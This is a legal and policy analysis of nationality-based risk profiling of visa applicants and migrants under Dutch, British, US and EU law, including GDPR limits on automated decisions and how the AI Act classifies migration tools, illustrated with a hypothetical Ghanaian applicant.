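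Nationality can still be a good guide to race, even when most people of that race hold other nationalities. Suppose 200 Black passengers arrive at an airport and 10 of them are Ghanaian. An officer who assumed that every Black passenger was Ghanaian would be wrong 95% of the time. But if the only other Ghanaian to arrive was Ama's neighbour, who is of Lebanese descent, an officer who assumed that every Ghanaian was Black would be right in 10 cases out of 11. The judges rejected the inference from race to nationality, but whether nationality is a proxy for race depends on the inference from nationality to race.

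The judgment leaves open whether distinctions by nationality are prohibited, but its reasoning weakens the ministry's frequent defence that a profile never uses nationality alone. If Ama were Thai, she would not match the profile for unmarried Ghanaians, so her nationality is decisive even though her marital status and purpose of travel also count. Including other traits is therefore not a sufficient defence, though the ministry can still argue that nationality is not race or that the difference in treatment is justified.

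The government has also interpreted the ruling in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In May 2023 it concluded that the ruling applied only to the border police and had no direct consequences for other data-driven profiling, according to *Principes voor profilering* (2026), a report by the state commission on discrimination and racism (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme). Less than four months later, the foreign minister cited the ruling in support of profiling visa applicants.

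### The data protection officer and the state's lawyers

An earlier data protection officer agreed with the ministry that the profiles were lawful, according to the answers published by the Tweede Kamer. A successor disagreed and advised the ministry in March 2021 to stop profiling immediately, but the ministry did not follow this advice.

The ministry asked the Landsadvocaat, the law firm that represents the Dutch state, to respond to the officer's objections. The firm did so in *Gebruik nationaliteitsgegevens bij visumaanvraag, n.a.v. advies FG en onderzoek AP* (2023), a five-page note written five weeks after the Hague ruling. The officer had argued that nationality indirectly reveals race or ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The officer also thought the ministry had not shown a sufficient link between nationality and risk, and apparently wanted proof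 that the link was causal.

The lawyers replied that nationality alone does not reveal ethnicity, but advised the ministry to treat it as ethnic data to be safe, because officials who handle a visa application also process the applicant's birthplace and photograph. They did not think this made the profiling discriminatory. They distinguished selecting people by skin colour from considering nationality, among other traits, when deciding how to handle an application.

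As evidence of a link with risk, the lawyers cited the ministry's examples of businesses in several countries that help people obtain visas fraudulently. They also cited the visa handbook in which the European Commission tells consulates to consider nationality, local circumstances and personal history when deciding how thoroughly to examine an application.

The officer's demand for proof of causation was probably too strict. A reliably higher overstay rate among visitors of one nationality can be relevant even if their nationality does not cause it. But the lawyers' examples are weak evidence of such a pattern. Fraudulent agencies could operate in both Ghana and Thailand while 2% of applicants used them in one country and 0.1% in the other. The Dutch profiles also do not measure this kind of fraud directly.

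The minister told parliament that outside experts, including the Landsadvocaat (the state's lawyers), considered the use of nationality necessary, proportionate and not discriminatory. The Landsadvocaat was more cautious about the legal basis for using it, calling its own position defensible but accepting that others might disagree and that an explicit article in the EU Visa Code would have been more convincing.

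The Visa Code prohibits consular staff from discriminating on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, but its list of prohibited grounds does not include nationality. That omission supports the ministry's view that nationality and race are legally different. Ama can still rely on the prohibition if she can show that nationality served as a substitute for race.

She may need that rule, because other protections are harder to use from Accra. In *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights held that a Syrian family applying for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut was outside Belgium's jurisdiction and so could not rely on the convention. Article 1 of the Dutch constitution guarantees equal treatment to everyone "in the Netherlands". Ama's sister in Rotterdam could more easily invoke these protections, for example by arguing that the ministry makes it harder for people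 with Ghanaian relatives to have family visit.

### British law and the ministerial exception

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include colour, nationality, and ethnic or national origins, so it matters less whether nationality is a proxy for race. Treating Ghanaians worse because they are Ghanaian is direct race discrimination, which an authority normally cannot justify, even with accurate statistics.

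The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this principle to border checks in 2004. British officers at Prague airport had questioned passengers to stop people travelling to Britain to claim asylum, and had treated Roma with more suspicion than other Czechs. In one set of observations, they refused almost 90% of Roma and 0.2% of others. The judges found direct discrimination because the law required officers to treat each passenger as an individual. They reached this finding even though the officers had a statistical reason for their suspicion, as many of the asylum seekers were Roma.

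Parliament has made a large exception for immigration. A minister can personally authorise officials to discriminate by nationality, or by ethnic or national origin, in a particular class of cases, and immigration legislation can also permit it. The exception does not cover colour, so a minister could authorise closer checks on Ghanaians but not on Black applicants.

These authorisations can make nationality-based scoring lawful without a court having to decide whether the statistics are good enough. The Home Office withdrew its visa streaming tool before the hearing, so no judge decided whether an authorisation could cover such a tool.

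Even with an authorisation, officials must consider the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to check whether their face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not need proof that the software was biased. An applicant could make a similar argument about an immigration tool that the Home Office had never properly tested.

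### Why US courts rarely intervene

American courts give Congress and the president wide discretion over immigration policy, including whom to admit. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld a law excluding Chinese labourers. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it voted five to four to uphold restrictions on travellers from several countries, most of them predominantly Muslim. The majority accepted the policy because national security could plausibly explain it, despite the president's earlier statements about Muslims.

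Ama would have little chance of challenging a US visa refusal. Foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter the country, and courts generally do not review consular officers' decisions. A federal law prohibits nationality discrimination in issuing immigrant visas, but it does not cover the visitor visa she would apply for. The United States has ratified the UN convention on racial discrimination but declared that individuals cannot enforce it directly in American courts.

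People already in the United States have more rights, because the Constitution protects everyone in the country, including non-citizens. But an unequal effect normally doesn't violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection unless officials intended to discriminate. If ICE's Hurricane Score gave Somalis higher ratings than equally risky Mexicans, the Somalis would usually have to prove that intent. An email showing that officials had added a factor to target Somalis would help them far more than statistics alone. Such proof is very hard to find when the scoring factors are secret.

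People can also challenge a stop under the constitution's ban on unreasonable searches and seizures. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that border patrol officers could not stop a car merely because its occupants looked Mexican, but could treat their appearance as one relevant factor. In September 2025 the court temporarily lifted an order that had barred immigration agents in the Los Angeles area from basing stops solely on ethnicity, language, location and type of work. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in support that ethnicity could count alongside other factors, which is very similar to the Dutch state's argument that the Hague judges had rejected.

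Procedural challenges can succeed without proof of racial intent, as in the New York detention case. A similar challenge to a risk score could focus on whether officials followed the law and considered each person's circumstances.

### The 2026 calls to stop profiling

Amnesty International concluded in 2026 that risk profiling in migration, law enforcement and social security is inherently discriminatory. It argues that data about past offences reflect earlier inequalities, so predictions based on them inevitably target marginalised groups. Governments would therefore have to justify the difference in treatment, and Amnesty finds too little evidence of benefit to justify it. Removing race or nationality from the data would not solve the problem, because other traits can reveal them.

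Amnesty's proposed ban would cover simple rules as well as learned models, and would apply even if a human made the final decision. Amnesty argues that the unequal treatment begins when an authority selects someone for extra checks. This is a good answer to the Dutch ministry's argument that an officer still decides every visa application, because an intensive check can take up Ama's time even if the officer eventually grants her visa.

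Amnesty's claim that such predictions lack a reliable basis is less convincing for overstaying than for crime or benefit fraud, because Entry/Exit System records could show whether a profile finds more overstayers than random selection does. Good results would provide the evidence Amnesty considers missing, but they would not automatically make the profile lawful.

The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme reached a similar conclusion about the Dutch government in May 2026. The government set up this advisory body partly in response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's discriminatory profiling contributed to wrongful fraud accusations. The commission recommended stopping current uses of data-driven profiling and limiting its spread. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described the proposal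 as a halt until safeguards are in place.

The commission accepts distinctions by nationality when nationality has a specific legal role, as in the Schengen rules on who may travel freely. In other cases, it considers that nationality overlaps with race or ethnicity in practice, and it requires a strict justification for using it. By this standard, the ministry can use nationality to decide whether Ama needs a visa, but using it to decide how closely to examine her application is much harder to defend.

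Most of the experts drafting a Dutch technical standard for profiling algorithms think that indirect racial distinctions could be justified in theory. Amnesty and two other organisations in the group argue that no such justification exists in practice for government risk profiling, and that the standard should not allow for one.

The commission proposes checking everyone or selecting people at random instead. Intensive checks for every visa applicant would be slow, but the ministry could use random selection for part of the workload. If it sent a random 5% of all applications to the intensive track, a Ghanaian and a Thai applicant would have the same chance of selection.

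The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme repeated its call in its final report, published in June after four years of work. Two days later, *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations on profiling. The government has postponed its response to them until it replies to the final report.

The Dutch government set out its general position on 29 June in a reply to a Council of Europe anti-racism body. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2026) accepts that risk profiles must never lead to prohibited distinctions, but notes that they are sometimes considered useful and effective, and does not announce a halt to their use.

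The minister instead plans to publish a draft bill for consultation in the first half of 2027. The bill would extend the Dutch equal treatment act to the government's actions towards citizens when it applies its rules. The act does not currently cover most of these actions. Under the bill, people could complain to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights about discrimination by the government without first going to court. But to complain about a profile, they would need to know that it had affected them.

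## Limits from data protection and AI law

People can also challenge a score without proving discrimination. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions and gives people the right to see and correct their data. The EU's AI Act will add duties for organisations that build or use certain scoring systems, but for migration these duties begin only in December 2027.

### When a score counts as a decision

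Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A government can usually avoid Article 22 by having an official make the final decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder with a judgment on credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had turned down a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase entries she considered wrong. The agency told her the score and outlined its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions about loans.

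The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the judges reasoned, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work. OQ would also have been unable to get an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have had to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

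A score that counts as a decision is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. Such a law must include safeguards against errors and discriminatory effects. It must also let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision.

### Whether a visa track meets the test

If Ama argues that her place on the intensive track was an automated decision, the ministry has a good reply. Officers approved 67% of intensive applications in March 2023, whereas in the credit case the banks turned down nearly everyone with a low score. The credit judgment depended on that finding about the banks, as a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. The intensive track is also not a legal ground for refusal.

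In the ministry's own audit, SigmaRed's central estimate was that a favourable profile was associated with an 87-point increase in the chance of approval. If that were right, the profile would clearly play a determining role in the decision, which would weaken this reply. The estimate is almost certainly far too high, but the ministry cannot easily use the audit to defend the algorithm while disregarding this number.

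Ama would do better to argue that the track itself is the decision, whatever the officer does afterwards. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly, to include measures that significantly affect someone, and software assigns the track without human involvement. She would still have to show that the track affects her significantly. An intensive application typically takes a week longer than one on the fast track, which is hard to equate with losing a loan. If the extra checks took three months and she missed her sister's wedding, her argument would be much stronger.

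The judges' concern about split responsibility helps the visa applicant less, because the foreign ministry both runs the algorithm and decides on the visa, whereas SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. Although the officer cannot open the profile, the ministry can, so it could explain the score. The situation is closer to the SCHUFA case when a hit comes from another body, such as the labour inspectorate, whose records the ministry may not be able to explain.

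The Dutch government defends risk selection in general by citing the national data protection authority's October 2024 advice on tools used by the tax office, the benefits service and customs. According to the government's answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2025), the authority thinks automated selection falls outside Article 22 if officials use it only to decide whether to take steps such as asking questions or collecting information, and if any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human involvement.

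The visa algorithm may not meet the second condition. The authority expects the official to know how the selection works and how it affects the final decision. The official must at least check whether the assumption behind the selection is true of the individual. An officer who sees only "intensive" and a short description of the hit can check whether Ama is likely to go home, but not why the algorithm treats unmarried Ghanaians on family visits as a risk. The ministry could largely solve this by showing officers the full profile, its refusal and hit rates, and the date it took effect. The extra information might also make officers more suspicious, so the ministry would need to test its effect.

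If a court treated the track as an automated decision, the ministry would need a law that authorises it. The general Dutch exception does not cover decisions based on profiling, so the authorisation would have to come from other legislation.

Britain's Home Office also relies on human involvement to defend its IPIC tool, which Privacy International disputes in its complaint.

### The limits on air passenger screening

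The most detailed limits on profiling travellers come from the CJEU's *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights organisation of that name had challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on airline booking data. The court upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly.

Under the directive, a Passenger Information Unit compares bookings with databases and with criteria set in advance. The judges allowed comparisons only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. The unit may not search the intelligence services' databases at will, because this could produce detailed profiles of people who have merely booked a flight.

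The requirement to set criteria in advance rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, an official cannot properly review the hit and the passenger cannot show that it was discriminatory.

It is less clear whether a unit could use a model that learned from past cases but no longer changes. An official can read a logistic regression with four fixed weights, but a large neural network has the opacity that worried the judges even when its weights are fixed. Their wording addresses change without review, while their reasoning also applies to opacity.

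The Dutch visa algorithm would be a difficult case under the same standard, although the judgment does not cover visas. Officials chose its thresholds in advance, but the groups that count as high-risk can change every month as new applications come in. Officers could therefore assess Ama using new criteria that no human has reviewed.

The directive bans criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and several other traits. The judges extended this ban to indirect discrimination, so a unit may not use a neutrally worded criterion that puts people with one of these traits at a particular disadvantage. The judges mentioned no exception in this passage for a disadvantage that a government can justify, which would make the rule stricter than the usual test for indirect discrimination.

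The criteria must also single out people whom officials could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The judges suggested that units look at how passengers prepare for and make their journeys. For example, a criterion might combine a ticket bought in cash an hour before departure with a detour through two distant airports. The criteria must account for exonerating circumstances, so the unit might exclude a courier who has made the same odd journey every month for years. Officials must regularly update the criteria to reduce false positives.

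Even then, a member of staff must review every hit individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority. Each country must give reviewers clear, objective standards. If the software flags 60 passengers and a reviewer finds reasonable grounds for suspicion in only 10 cases, the unit must not pass on the other 50 names. If nearly all 60 passengers belonged to one ethnic group, the reviewer would also have to consider whether the criterion was discriminatory. When the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion.

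Governments may use the booking data only to fight terrorism and serious crime. The CJEU added in a press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), that they may not extend the system to travel within the EU to improve border controls or combat illegal immigration. They also may not keep every passenger's data for five years. After six months, they may keep a passenger's data only if they have objective evidence of a link between that passenger and terrorism or serious crime.

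### What the judgment means for ETIAS

The judgment interprets the air passenger directive, so it does not directly settle what Frontex may put in the ETIAS screening rules. But the judges based many of the judgment's limits on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also applies to ETIAS.

ETIAS already has some of the same safeguards. Officials must review every hit and may not decide automatically on the basis of a risk indicator. The legal scholars Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, doubt that this is enough. They point out that the regulation does not require officials to include facts about the applicant in their assessment. A busy official could therefore repeat the software's result in different words. The air passenger judgment is a better model because it requires written standards for reviewers.

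The biggest conflict is that the judges wanted criteria that identify suspicious conduct, while the ETIAS indicators describe who people are, for example by nationality, age and occupation. Kofi could match the indicator for young cooks from Toronto without having done anything unusual. The planned profiling of visa applicants is slightly closer to the judges' approach because it adds the purpose of the trip, the destination and the country of first entry.

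The EU could defend ETIAS by arguing that its lawmakers expressly permitted these traits and that a hit leads only to a closer look at an application, not to a police investigation. That distinction is fair, but an indicator for one city can still discriminate indirectly by putting Black residents at a disadvantage, whether the next step is an interview or a police check. In the Belgian challenge to ETIAS now before the CJEU, the judges could clarify how far their earlier reasoning applies.

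The ban on self-learning systems would still allow the use of AI to prepare the indicators. Karaiskou and Vavoula cite a non-public 2022 eu-LISA report that describes this use. Frontex officials could check a model's suggestion by calculating the share of people in the group it identifies who had overstayed, and then use that rate to justify the indicator. The greater danger is that they would adopt the suggestion without this check.

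### Which migration tools are high-risk under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems by what their providers intend them to do. It lists high-risk uses in eight areas, one of which is migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation, and its web page *Migration, asylum and border control management* explain how the Commission would apply the list for this area. The table shows how some typical tools would be classified if they use AI.

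| Tool | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flags individual visa or ETIAS applicants for closer checks | High-risk | It assesses a risk posed by a particular person |
| Infers an asylum seeker's origin from speech | High-risk | The result helps an official assess the claim |
| Checks an applicant's route or contacts against phone data | High-risk | The result helps an official assess the evidence |
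| Lists all location data on a phone without interpreting them | Exempt | It only prepares material for an official |
| Looks for signs of lying in a border interview | High-risk | It works like a lie detector |
| Identifies travellers from live camera images at a border post | High-risk | It identifies people for border control |
| Predicts how many migrants will arrive next month | Not on the high-risk list | It does not assess individuals |

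Germany's dialect software clearly resembles the second example. The country's phone reports are harder to classify. A report that only lists locations could be exempt, but the software behind the German reports selects the five countries with the most calls and looks for indications of origin, so it does more than pass on data.

A provider can claim an exemption for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, prepare material for an assessment, improve work that a human has already completed, or detect patterns in past decisions. Systems that profile people do not qualify. The Commission interprets profiling very broadly in this context, and includes applying a group's overstay rate to a named traveller to flag them.

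A provider also cannot take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. Under Article 22, by contrast, a score may no longer count as an automated decision if an officer thoroughly reviews every application.

The Commission's examples include a system that ranks visa applicants by predicted overstay risk, using nationality and similar proxies, and puts certain groups on intensive tracks. This closely resembles what the Dutch algorithm does for Ama. But the Act covers only AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The Dutch ministry says officials wrote the algorithm's rules, and the ministry's 2025 inventory listed no high-risk AI.

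The ministry is probably right if the software only counts refusals and hits and compares the rates with fixed thresholds. If the ministry replaced those thresholds with a learned model, the system would become high-risk, even if nearly all applicants were assigned to the same tracks as before. Yet applicants have just as much reason to want an independent check of the simpler version.

Splitting a system into an AI part and a simple part would not avoid the rules. In another of the Commission's examples, an AI program finds groups with high overstay rates and a separate non-AI program flags travellers who belong to them. The combination is high-risk, although neither part is on its own. ETIAS would fit this description if AI helped to find the risks behind its screening rules, even though the final comparison with Kofi's form used fixed indicators.

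Some systems could be illegal altogether. The Act prohibits certain forms of social scoring. The Commission warns that this may include a general trustworthiness score that authorities build from migrants' behaviour over time, especially if they use it in unrelated contexts. If a government lowered Ama's score for a critical post and then used it to decide on her visa, a work permit and a school place for her child, that would be much closer to the ban than using an overstay score for one visa application. Tools that predict crimes from someone's gaze or speech may also be banned.

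The restrictions on live face recognition by law enforcement are weaker at borders because they apply only in publicly accessible spaces. These include the general areas of an airport but not the area where officers check passports. Police would need to meet strict conditions to scan Ama in the arrivals hall but not in the passport queue, where the system would probably count as high-risk.

### Duties and dates after the 2026 amendments

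High-risk systems are legal if their providers and users meet the Act's requirements. Providers must assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, and the system must be accurate and allow human oversight. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also lists risk management, quality management and a plan for monitoring the system after its release among the requirements. An outside body must also assess some biometric systems.

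For a visa score, risk management could mean testing before launch whether honest applicants from some countries are wrongly flagged more often than those from others. Monitoring could then show whether the gap grows once officers use the score.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 with a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed many of these duties.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk migration systems begin to apply; the original date was 2 August 2026 |
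| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the EU's large databases |

The Act also gives a grace period to some systems that are already available before the rules begin (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For public authorities, this period ends in August 2030 in any event (datalawgy, *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*). A consulate that bought a scoring tool in November 2027 might therefore have almost three years longer to comply than one that bought a newly released tool a month later.

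The AI Act will not fully apply to the migration databases until after 2028, although the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives that year for the Act to take full effect. If ETIAS started in 2027 with AI components, it could screen millions of people before those components had to comply. The delay gives eu-LISA time to adapt several connected systems at once, but ETIAS has not launched, so the EU could still build it to the new standards from the start. Data protection law and the Charter apply in the meantime.

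### Notice: learning why the application failed

Suppose the officer doubts that Ama would leave on time and refuses her visa. Her application drew attention for two reasons she doesn't know about: she matched the profile for unmarried Ghanaians on family visits, and the ministry's database had wrongly joined her details to the record of another Ama, who overstayed in 2024.

The applicant's refusal form lists 17 grounds, and the officer ticks the box for "reasonable doubts" about her intention to leave. Karaiskou and Vavoula identify this box as one of four that could conceal a risk hit in the planned EU profiling of visa applicants. Officials do not appear to have to use the form's space for additional remarks.

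The CJEU has already criticised this kind of form. In *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020), a case against the Dutch foreign minister, two people were refused visas as a possible threat to public policy, internal security or public health. The court held that the authority cannot just choose a ground from a standard list. It must also give the essence of its reasons, so that the applicant can decide whether and how to appeal.

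This helps Ama find out about the supposed overstay, because the officer relied on it as a fact. But it may not reveal her profile, because the track is not a ground for refusal and the officer could explain the decision fully without mentioning the algorithm.

The Dutch government accepts that people cannot know what role risk selection played unless someone tells them. The data protection authority has advised agencies to make the use of risk selection sufficiently clear if it affected how they handled an application. That description fits a visa track well. In July 2025 the government was still asking public bodies how they could always inform people when risk selection had led to a decision, and it refused parliament's request to publish all profiling algorithms in central government.

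Kofi would have a slight advantage if officials refused him under ETIAS. The refusal form must name the country whose objection caused the refusal, and officials must fill in a box with facts and additional reasons. But they could still write only that he poses an "illegal immigration risk". The ETIAS regulation does not require the authorities to mention profiling in the general information they must publish, so he might never suspect that his job and home city had triggered a hit.

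### Access: seeing the data behind the decision

Ama can ask the ministry for a copy of her personal data. If the copy includes the overstay, she will notice the mistake, because she has never been to Europe. The revised EU rules also let her ask any participating country for her data in the shared visa database, and that country must deal with the request within a month. If it did not enter the data, it has seven days to contact the country that did.

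Applicants rarely use this right. Between September 2011 and December 2015, people made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the shared visa database. Many probably did not know they could. In an earlier survey by the EU's fundamental rights agency, only 11% of about 570 visa applicants said they had been told how the authorities would process their data. Others may fear that a request will count against them when they next apply, or may be unable to find a specialised lawyer.

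A copy of the data may not explain the score. The GDPR guarantees "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision falls under Article 22. If the ministry is right that the track is not such a decision, it can argue that it owes Ama no explanation of the profile. To be certain of getting one, she would first have to show that the algorithm had strongly influenced her refusal, which she would need the explanation to do.

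Her right of access also covers only data about her. If the hit concerned a friend whom her sister had once sponsored, the ministry might withhold the details to protect the friend's privacy. Under the revised visa database rules, authorities can also withhold information contained in the opinions that officials write when they review a hit. The data protection authority can check the withheld information for her, but she cannot respond to claims in it without seeing them.

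A US authority might tell her even less, since the Department of Homeland Security exempts its risk assessments of travellers from disclosure.

### Correction: changing every copy of a mistake

Suppose Ama does discover the overstay. The immigration service's record is accurate, because the other Ama did overstay. The mistake is the link between the two records in the foreign ministry's database, so she has to ask the ministry to separate them. If the link has also produced a note in another authority's file, she must find that authority and make a second request.

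If an authority decides that an entry in the shared visa database is correct, it must explain why in writing and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. She can sue the body responsible for the data or complain to a data protection authority, which must inform her of progress or the outcome within three months. Either route could correct a wrong link, but not the refusal, because the entry accurately records that she was refused, even if the officer's reason was wrong.

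She cannot correct the profile this way either, because her age group, nationality, marital status and purpose of travel are all accurate. The profile may be misleading because officers refused too many other Ghanaians, but the refusal rate is a statistic about a group, not an error in her file. The right to correction works much better for mistaken identities and typing errors than for biased inferences.

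ETIAS would make it easier to know whom to contact. Kofi could send a request to Frontex's Central Unit or to the national office responsible, and either would have to reply within 30 days. Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome this arrangement but fear that the Central Unit could forward difficult requests to national offices. They also find it unclear how he could challenge a refusal by the Central Unit without starting again with a national office.

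Some databases are designed in ways that make errors hard to correct. In Eurodac, the database for asylum seekers, officials could not change an incorrect registration number and had to register the person again. This created two records for one person, and a later search could find both. Courts have overturned several decisions that relied on incorrect Eurodac data, but only after the errors had affected people's cases. In Britain, the data protection regulator reprimanded the Home Office because staff using its Helios border system had no working procedure for correcting errors.

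### Appeal: getting a judge to examine the score

Ama can appeal the refusal in the Netherlands, under Dutch law. From Accra, she would have to deal with an unfamiliar legal system in another language and probably pay a lawyer. If she wins, the family event she wanted to attend may already be over.

The court might also examine only the officer's stated reason. If Ama proved that she did not overstay, the judge could order a new decision. But if the intensive checks had also found an unexplained deposit, the judge might uphold the refusal without asking why the ministry had checked her so closely.

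In *Ligue des droits humains*, the CJEU held that air passengers must be able to understand how the screening criteria and programs work, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves during the administrative procedure. Once a case reaches a court, the judges must be able to examine the criteria and the evidence, and so must the passenger, unless this would threaten state security. The CJEU based this rule partly on *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, a visa case, so a visa applicant's lawyer can reasonably argue that it also applies to visa scores.

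Karaiskou and Vavoula accept that state security could justify withholding a terrorist profile, but not every profile with a loose connection to public security.

The same scholars propose that authorities state in a refusal whether software flagged the applicant. If the flag came from a database, the form should include the names of the database and the country that entered the record. If it came from a profile, the authority should explain the reasoning in plain language, even if it keeps the exact indicators secret, and state which facts the official considered. In Ama's case, two or three sentences in the space for additional remarks would have been enough to reveal the other woman's overstay.

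The AI Act will eventually also let people complain to the authority that supervises AI products. This would not help Ama if the Dutch algorithm does not count as AI, and complaints about AI in the EU's large databases may have to wait until the end of 2030.
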